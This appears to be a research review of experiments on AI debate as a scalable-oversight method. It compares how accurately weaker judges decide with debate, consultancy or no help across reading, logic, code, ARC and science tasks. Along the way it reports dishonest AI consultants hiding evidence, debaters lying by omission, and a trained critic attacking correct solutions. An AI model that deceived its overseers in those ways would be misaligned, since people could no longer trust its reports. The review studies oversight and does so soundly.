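To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from several models, varying how many drafts each debater wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. They ran a tournament and used the debaters' wins to give each an Elo rating, the chess measure that Engels and colleagues used in their oversight study. This rating depends only on which debater the judge believes, so it requires no answer key. Khan and colleagues then used the answer key to give each debater two more ratings, one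 for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When copies of the same debater faced each other on new questions, the judge was also more accurate if the debater was highly rated. In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Human judges of debates also did worse when the debaters were weaker. GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141 and the weakest of the three models shown to human judges was rated −60, so the rating formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of debates between them.

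This supports prediction 6 well, with one complication. Developers train these models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues saw them concede when they had to defend a wrong answer. Some of the truth's advantage may therefore come from a reluctance to lie, which a deceptive model wouldn't have. That reluctance probably isn't the whole explanation, because choosing the most persuasive drafts improved consultants' lies more than their true arguments, and favored the truth only when there was an opponent.

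### Why the early results were so different

The size of the gain depends heavily on what the judge had without the debate.

| Experiment | What the judge saw of the story | Accuracy without a debate | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Everything for 90 seconds, plus excerpts | 73.3% | −1.6 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Everything, within five minutes, plus excerpts | 81.0% | −3.3 |
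| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations | About 50% | About +34 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations | About 50% | About +28 |
| Radhakrishnan, untrained judge | Quotations | 67.2% | +5.9 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judge | Quotations | 48% | +28 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations | 60% | +28 |

Radhakrishnan's judge could guess two-thirds of the answers without any help. The questions weren't restricted to science fiction, as Michael's and Khan's were. One, from a magazine article about real politics, asks for the most "foolproof" way for a president to carry on an affair, and general knowledge can help a judge answer it.

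Time pressure doesn't explain Parrish's null results well. Most workers answered before their 90 seconds were up, and pilot tests with limits between 60 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy. The arguments didn't help with a five-minute limit either.

Interaction between the judge and the debaters doesn't explain the later successes. Khan and colleagues ran human debates with and without questions from the judge, and the judges were equally accurate in both. When an AI judge asked the questions, accuracy fell.

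The skill of the debaters matters, but it doesn't fully explain Michael's flat result with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues used a version of the same model in their first pilot, without picking among drafts, and their human judges still did better with debate than with consultancy. Differences in prompts or judges may explain why the two results differ.

### What happens without quotations?

Khan and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of prediction 3. Again using GPT-4-Turbo in every role, they compared versions of the task with both quotations and arguments, with arguments alone, and with quotations alone. As predicted, the judge was less accurate without quotations in both debate and consultancy, because lying was easier.

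Surprisingly, quotations alone worked much better than quotations with arguments. The arguments helped the liar more than the honest debater. Parrish's judges were also slightly more accurate with excerpts alone, though that difference could be chance. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because arguments are easier for people to read and closer to how people would use these systems.

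The test removed the quotations, so it doesn't isolate the value of verification. Isolating it would require letting debaters quote as before and removing only the software's labels. The labels aren't enough, since AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to, and weaker debaters made up more quotations. Nobody seems to have varied only the permitted length of quotations, and the existing studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show its effect.

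### Is an opponent less useful when one passage settles the question?

Prediction 2 implies that debate should have only a small advantage over consultancy when one quotation settles the question, and a larger one when the answer depends on the whole story. No study seems to have split its results this way. Michael and colleagues left out questions that the dataset's readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation might have ended the debate. Their ten-point gap between debate and consultancy therefore concerns the questions on which an opponent should be most useful, and they have no results for easy-to-quote questions to compare it with.

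Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters by self-play on the same dataset and split their results by question difficulty instead. They apparently count a question as easy if the debating model could answer it itself.

| Questions | One consultant | Two consultants side by side | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beats a single consultant by nine points on both easy and hard questions. A question can be hard for a small model even when one sentence contains the answer, so this result doesn't clearly count against prediction 2. It would if the easy questions were mostly those that a single passage settles. Compared with using two consultants who can't answer each other, allowing rebuttals adds 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. The theory would suggest a larger gain on hard questions, but I wouldn't put much weight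 on a difference this small.

Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge chose wrongly and recorded the causes, often more than one per transcript. In 26% of the failed debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, compared with 5% of the failed consultancies. Since 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies failed, that is about 3% of all debates and 1% of all consultancies. This is weak evidence that debate loses some of its advantage when no quotation is decisive, the reverse of what prediction 2 implies. However, researchers assigned these causes by hand, and when a consultant hid evidence, they may have recorded that obvious cause without looking for others.

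A proper test would be easy to run. QuALITY already includes readers' judgments of how much of the text each question requires, so an experimenter could run debate and consultancy, with the same debaters and judge, on questions judged to need little of the text and on questions judged to need much of it.

### Missing information and exposed lies

Debate could help a judge who hasn't read the story in two ways. The debaters might tell the judge what happens in it, which a single debater could do without an opponent, or one debater might show that the other is lying.

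Access to source material can greatly improve a judge's accuracy, even without debate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this by asking AI judges whether source documents supported 1,100 claims. A middling model with the source beat a leading model without it by 11.9 percentage points. In another test, on summaries of news stories, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it caught no more of the errors, but it became more accurate because it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences.

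Debate beats consultancy because of which passages the judge sees, not how much of the story. In Michael's experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. In 52% of the failed human consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and in Khan's experiment the figure was 74%. A judge who asks a consultant for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether it doesn't exist or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

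The lie is usually an omission, which fits prediction 2. The opponent exposes it by supplying the missing information, so the two explanations overlap.

Rebuttal in the narrower sense, where one debater answers the other, seems to add little for AI judges. Arnesen's result with two consultants supports this, and Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, with weaker judges getting noticeably worse after that. People may gain more from replies. In a quarter of the human debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could respond to the other. But judges may also have stopped early in many debates that they got right.

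Many of the remaining errors were the honest debater's fault. Khan and colleagues found poor choices of quotation in 67% of failed debates, often because the honest debater didn't use a passage in the story that would have proved the point. In the theory, the honest debater never misses such a passage.

### Where this stands in 2026

No known replication of these comparisons uses models from 2025 or 2026. The best available figures come from GPT-4-Turbo, which is several generations old. Guan and Hou's 2026 experiments on QuALITY produced no comparable accuracy figures.

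A replication would need new stories. The ones in these experiments are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warned that GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. This isn't a problem for a debater, which is supposed to know the story, but an AI judge might remember the ending. GPT-4-Turbo's 48% accuracy in direct judging suggests that it didn't, but a newer model might.

The nearest recent evidence is from Carro and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The experiment had no hidden text and no software to verify quotations, but debate still raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. This result contradicts a strict reading of prediction 3, that debate is useless without evidence that nobody can fake. The weaker reading, that such evidence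 makes debate work better, remains plausible, but Carro and colleagues didn't test it.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, object that most positive findings come from judges who were denied the reference material. They call this an artificial barrier and say that a judge who lacks information is a poor stand-in for one who lacks ability. I think they are right about ability, since these judges could have answered most of the questions by reading the story. But an overseer may also face more evidence than anyone has time to read, such as months of an AI system's activity logs, and hiding the story from the judge is a reasonable way to model that problem.

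## Does debate help when the judge sees everything and must follow the reasoning?

In mathematics, logic, code and science tasks, the question gives the judge all the information the debaters have, but the debaters are better at working out the answer. These tasks also look most like the ones in the theorems, because a calculation or a program consists of steps that somebody can check one at a time. They should therefore be a good test of prediction 1 (the judge must be better at steps than at whole questions), prediction 4 (debate's advantage grows with length) and prediction 5 (debate fails when nobody can find the flaw in a fragile argument).

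### Nine tasks and four judges

The widest comparison of tasks is still the one that Kenton and colleagues published in 2024. They turned nine datasets into questions with two candidate answers and used 128 questions from each:

- Three tasks hid a text from the judge. These were the QuALITY stories, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA in which the debaters could quote an expert's explanation of the answer. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine.
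- Five tasks hid nothing. These were GPQA without the explanation, MMLU (school and college exam questions), TruthfulQA, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and PrOntoQA (logic puzzles written by a program).
- One task, MMMU, combined college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides for three rounds, picking the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

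Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend an assigned answer. The comparison with direct judging depended on both the task and the judge:

| Judge | Text hidden (3 tasks) | Nothing hidden (5 tasks) | Images (1 task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain from debate | Direct judging better | Cannot read images |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Cannot read images |
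| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Cannot read images |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Direct judging better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The middle column partly fits prediction 1. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, as Kenton and colleagues suspect, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as able as the debaters and didn't need them. Debate should therefore have helped the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0. Only GPT-3.5 improved significantly, and with four judges tested, its p-value of 0.037 could easily be due to chance.

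Debate also lost much of its advantage over consultancy when the adviser could choose its side. On the five tasks with nothing hidden, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge could match that accuracy by always believing it. When the adviser chose its side, the strongest judge was about as accurate with consultancy as with debate, and the weaker judges were more accurate with consultancy. On the questions where the adviser chose wrongly, judges were much more accurate with debate. Kenton and colleagues consider those cases the most important for training, because rewarding wrong answers teaches the system to repeat them.

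### The judge was shown the faulty step and missed it

PrOntoQA should suit debate very well. Each puzzle gives some facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and some rules, and asks whether a conclusion like "Fae is not herbivorous" follows. The two candidate answers are a correct chain of deductions and a copy in which the experimenters changed "is" to "is not" or the reverse. A judge can check any one deduction using only the line before it and the rule it applies.

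Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and in the other the honest debater had argued badly. Often the losing debater had pointed out the actual flaw in its opponent's argument, which narrowed the debate to the right step, but the judge still got that step wrong.

This is the most direct evidence we have about a judge's reliability at single steps, but it comes only from failures, so we can't infer from it how often the same judge got such steps right. Even if the judge got them right 99% of the time, the few puzzles it failed would still look like this.

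Twelve failed debates on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater picked an interpretation that suited its answer. Narrowing the dispute doesn't help when the two sides are answering different questions. In two others, the judge overlooked part of the question. Only one debate failed because the judge made a logical error.

Two other results from the same study also look odd under the theory. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Asking judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict made them less accurate or had no significant effect. Kenton and colleagues suggest that when they did this, weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments. They also suspect that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions but not to judge debates. If so, training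 them to judge debates might produce better results with the same debates.

### Grade-school mathematics is too short

In the GSM8K task, both candidate answers were short Python programs, only one of which produced the right number when run. Running them would have settled each question at once, but the judge could only read them.

Another set of experiments used only GSM8K, and a model wrote 100 wrong answers and supporting proofs. Seven models debated one another, each making a single statement, and four of the seven also served as judges. Debate only slightly outperformed consultancy and did not consistently outperform direct judging. Judges did not become more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

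The debaters' rankings suggest that this is because winning had little to do with mathematical ability. All four judges ranked GPT-4o fifth or lower among the seven debaters, although it was among the best of them at mathematics. As a judge, GPT-4o ranked the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo first. Two of the judges also favored the debater that was the same model as themselves or closely related to it.

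Prediction 4 also suggests that debate will help little on such problems, because most take only a few steps. A judge who gets each step right 99% of the time would check five steps without a mistake 95% of the time, leaving little for debate to improve. A much less reliable judge would have more to gain, but would also be more likely to get the disputed step wrong.

### When the critic can find the bug

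The strongest positive results come from harder problems and newer models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate on 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that connects the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is right.

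The debate format differed from the one in the 2024 study. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. Both then spoke for two rounds, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The experimenters assigned no sides, so the critic could agree with a solution it thought was right. In the main baseline, open consultancy, the same proposer defended the same solution without a critic.

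The experimenters scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. If 70% of the solutions were right, a judge who accepted everything would score 70% on accuracy but only 41 out of 100 on macro-F1.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
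|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |
| ARC | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| ARC | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

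The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge's verdict was right. It gives the share in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarizing what others had said.

Debate also beat a baseline close to direct judging, in which the judge saw only the problem and the proposed program. Adding the critic's opening statement to that baseline raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 from 66.1 to 84.6. The same addition gained 17.7 points for the Gemini pair and 14.0 for the Claude pair, and made no significant difference for the other two pairs. These judges already had all the information, so debate can help a judge with reasoning as well as with missing information.

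According to the experimenters, debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three pairs where debate helped, and neither held in the other two. With only five pairs, we can't tell which condition mattered more, or whether both reflect stronger models.

In the successful debates, the critic gave the judge something small to check. On code, it offered an input on which the program would fail. On ARC, it pointed to a place where the proposed rule conflicted with the grids. This is the kind of narrowing that prediction 1 requires. On code, the experimenters also tried two consultants who each wrote and defended a separate solution. This was not significantly better than one consultant for the larger Qwen judge, and it was worse for the smallest judge. The benefit of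 debate seems to have come from having someone examine the disputed solution.

### Did the judge check the critic or believe it?

In the three successful pairs, the judges' macro-F1 was within three points of their critics'. A judge who simply believed the critic would have scored about the same. The transcript review suggests that these judges did check, but checking seems to have added little to the critics' accuracy.

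Replacing the Qwen judge with a stronger one gave similar results. With the 122B model as judge, macro-F1 rose from 69.2 to 80.5 in consultancy but only from 83.3 to 83.7 in debate. Debate's advantage shrank to 3.3 points because the better judge needed less help. Performance with a critic was apparently already near the limit set by the critic's ability.

In the theorems, the judge can safely ignore whether a debater is honest because it checks the disputed step. These experiments are a weak test of that protection because the critic gained nothing by attacking a correct solution. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 did gain from such attacks, and it won almost every time until they limited how much it could write. We don't know whether the judges in the code and ARC experiments would have withstood such a critic.

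The judge's instructions also affected the results. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defense and to trace the program through an example. Some then invented their own failing inputs, often through arithmetic mistakes, and rejected programs that both debaters had correctly accepted. When the experimenters removed these instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's score as a judge in consultancy rose from 69.2 to 77.4, and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. So about half of debate's original advantage for the larger Qwen pair came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy score. The gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because more of its verdicts were in the wrong format.

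These mistakes are further evidence that a judge can fail at a single step. In the theory, tracing a program through one input is the judge's job, and a 35-billion-parameter model couldn't always do it.

### Why more rounds made no difference

The whole gain came from the first criticism. In the three successful pairs, the judge's verdict after the full debate matched its verdict after the critic's opening statement 94% to 99% of the time. This agrees with the 2024 finding that three rounds were no better than one.

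This doesn't count against the theory that longer debates let a judge decide harder problems, because that result concerns arguments too long to write out. When Alice can write out her whole solution, Bob needs to name only one faulty step, as in the gate-checking game and the whole-transcript version of doubly-efficient debate. A program and a completed grid are both solutions of this kind, so one good objection should be enough. Extra rounds would help only on problems whose full solutions don't fit into the debate, and neither study used such problems.

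Replies could matter more when the critic attacks every solution. The critic did this in the 2026 training experiment, where a reply from Alice made up for a weaker judge.

### When the answer key is wrong

Flaws in the benchmark may explain some poor results. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the same team found that judges accepted 30% of wrong programs without arguments and 90% with debate. They traced the increase to faulty tests and unclear instructions. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the tasks.

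One task is to produce a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten days for January 1 to January 10, and the judge accepted them. The official test required nine, so this counted as an error by the judge in the experiment, although the debaters and the judge had all read the instructions correctly.

The team left mathematics out of their main experiments for a related reason. In trial debates, they graded only the final answer, which could be right even when the argument for it was wrong. In one debate, the critic accepted the most important step of a proof without checking it, but the debate still counted as a success because the final answer was correct. In another, the critic called the proposer's logic sound and its arithmetic verified, although the answer was wrong.

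The 2026 training experiment has this limitation too, since the judge ruled only on Alice's final answer. In the theory, one faulty step is enough to lose. If Alice reached the correct answer despite a faulty step, a judge who followed the theory's rule would rule against her, and that verdict would be wrong according to the answer key.

### Science questions the judge cannot answer

The judge most clearly lacks ability in graduate-level science. Jiang and colleagues used GPQA, the larger SuperGPQA and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on more than 100 subjects. They asked pairs of strong models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to answer each question independently. They kept the 620 cases in which the two disagreed and one was right, so each model defended its own answer.

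The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, saw debates of up to five turns. Jiang and colleagues compared these debates with a cooperative method they call disagreement resolution, in which the two experts look for the premise or step on which their disagreement depends and may change their minds.

| Method | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two experts who don't see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
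| Experts who cooperate | 62.1% |
| Always believing the stronger expert | 64.6% |

Most or all of the apparent 30-point gain in accuracy from debate may have nothing to do with the arguments. Without a debate, the judge had to choose among all the options on the list. A debate showed it which two options two strong models had chosen. A coin toss between those two would be right 50% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were after reading the debates. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time after debates, so the arguments apparently led it toward the wrong answer.

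On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 64% with one pair of experts and 69% with the other, while Gemma-3-4B stayed close to 50%. This difference fits prediction 1, since the stronger judge had a better chance of following the arguments. In a further test that added GPT-4 as a judge, cooperation was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but debate was about three points better for the stronger ones.

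The cooperative method narrows a disagreement to a single step, but the judge rarely has to rule on that step. The experts ended up agreeing in all but about a dozen of the 620 cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer. So the 62.1% mostly measures how often the experts persuaded each other of the truth. They also agreed on wrong answers fairly often, and no opponent remained to object. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, and grant that a dishonest model would defeat both their method and debate. The result is useful for deciding how to use two honest experts, though believing the stronger one would have worked slightly better. It offers little guidance on how to supervise a system that might lie.

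### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues had both people and AIs judge their debates about little-known developments. One of the ten topics was supersonic aircraft, where the debaters might argue over whether United States policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
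| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly without debate, so debate couldn't raise their accuracy much. Gemma-3-4B could also answer a fair number on its own, but after the debates it did no better than guessing. A judge that can't assess the arguments may do worse by reading them than by answering without them, as happened to Gemma 7B in the 2024 study.

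The human result is encouraging but imprecise. The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions, and the percentages in the first row are consistent with a group of 92. The margin of error for a group that size is about ten percentage points either way, so accuracy after the debate was not clearly better than guessing. The improvement is statistically significant, though, because many people changed from a wrong answer to a right one. Carro and colleagues deliberately had about half of the participants start with a false general belief about their topic, which gave debate more errors to correct.

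Participants were also right more often when they were confident. In two of the debate conditions combined, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only about a quarter of judgements met that threshold. An overseer could use such a threshold to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to someone else.

These debates tested general plausibility more than reasoning. A typical disputed step was a historical fact that the judges could not look up because they had no source, so they could only decide which story was more coherent.

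Access to sources might not have been enough anyway. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people assessed answers from a model they had been told was right most of the time. In one study, they researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In another, 192 people answered questions on which GPT-4 was known to be right 75% of the time. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers, which gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy on the questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly.

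The 75% baseline is demanding because a judge can reach it by always believing the model. Kenton's 84% and Jiang's 64.6% are similar baselines. Few debate experiments report one, although a protocol that can't beat it doesn't improve accuracy on average. Such a protocol may still be useful if it catches errors that a judge who always believed the model would accept, as in Recchia's first study and in Kenton's debates with a free choice of side.

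### Three questions about each task

Prediction 1 requires a judge who can't already answer the question, can judge one step reliably, and gets to see a dispute about one step. Few of the experiments met all three requirements:

| Task | Could the judge already answer? | Could it judge one step? | Did the debate narrow to one step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | Probably, in the case of the strongest judge | Not in the 11 failures that Kenton and colleagues attribute to its logic | Often, since the loser had named the flaw |
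| Grade-school mathematics | Often, because the problems are short | Not measured | Unclear |
| Competition mathematics (2026 training) | About two-thirds of the problems | Not measured, but long critiques could sway it | Not by rule, since the judge ruled on the final answer |
| Programming | 52% to 65% of the problems | The larger Qwen judge usually, with some tracing errors | Yes, when the critic gave a failing input |
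| ARC puzzles | 13% to 29% | Apparently, in both pairs | Yes, when the critic showed a conflict with the grids |
| Graduate science | About a fifth of the selected questions | Not measured | Not in debate, and rarely for the judge to decide in cooperation |
| Unfamiliar technology | Most AI judges could, and most people couldn't | No source to check against | No, the debaters defended whole positions |

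ARC comes closest to meeting all three, and debate helped there in both pairs. Even a model that solves few of the puzzles can easily see a conflict between a rule and a grid once the critic points it out. NP problems work the same way, and here the certificate is the critic's objection, which shows that an answer is wrong. The ARC result is therefore good evidence that a judge can check what it couldn't find itself, but it doesn't show whether debate helps on problems that need a long exchange.

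### Nobody has varied the length

None of these experiments seems to have compared debate's advantage on short and long solutions, or on solutions with few and many necessary steps, so Prediction 4 remains untested. Comparing results across datasets wouldn't test it either, because competition problems differ from grade-school ones in difficulty as well as solution length.

Prediction 4 would be easy to test because a program generates the PrOntoQA puzzles. Experimenters could have it produce chains of 5, 20 and 80 deductions that all use the same kind of rule. A judge who is right about 98% of deductions would get through 5 of them without a mistake about 90% of the time, but through 80 only about 20% of the time. If debate's advantage didn't grow as the chains got longer, that would be evidence against the prediction.

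There is almost as little evidence on prediction 5. Most of the mathematics, logic and code problems are fragile, so debate should fail on them when the honest side can't find the wrong step. The two unsuccessful code pairs are a mild example, since their critics were no better than the judges at telling right programs from wrong ones. Across all five pairs, the critics assessed 76% to 91% of solutions correctly, so even good critics missed some errors.

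However, these were ordinary oversights. Nobody designed a solution so that an equally able opponent would miss its flaw, so the experiments don't show whether language models can produce obfuscated arguments about code or mathematics.

### Unmet conditions or the wrong theory?

The results may be weak because the experiments did not meet the theory's conditions, or because the theory describes such tasks poorly.

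For logic and code, unmet conditions explain much of the results. The PrOntoQA judge failed on steps that its debaters had correctly identified. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 31% with one. Unlike the debates in the theorems, these debates did not require a debater to commit to a list of steps, the opponent to choose one, or the judge to ignore everything else, so a persuasive paragraph could influence the verdict without identifying any error. Apart from the 2026 training experiment, the debaters had not trained against their judges.

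Science questions are harder to explain this way. A graduate chemistry question may depend on a fact the judge doesn't know, and splitting the argument may only produce several equally unfamiliar steps. If the debaters' advantage on these questions is mostly knowledge, as Lechner and colleagues suspect of AI in general, treating the judge as a slow but accurate computer leaves out the main difficulty. Gemma-3-4B's near-even accuracy on GPQA fits this account. But because the debates were free-form, it is also possible that the judge could have followed one well-chosen step but never received one.

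Experimenters could distinguish the two by measuring the debater and the judge separately. They could take solutions with one known error and record how often the honest debater names it. They could then show the judge only the wrong step and whatever it depends on, without any speeches, and record how often the judge recognizes the error. If the debater names the error 90% of the time and the judge recognizes it 95% of the time, debate should expose about 86% of the wrong solutions. Experimenters would also need to let a dishonest critic choose which step of a correct solution to attack.

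If real debates fell well short of 86%, the cause would probably be something in the debate itself, such as speech length, and stricter rules might fix it. If the judge did no better on isolated steps than on whole questions, the task wouldn't divide as the theory assumes, and better debaters wouldn't help. If both measurements were high and debate performed as calculated, the earlier weak results would have come from poor judges and loose rules.
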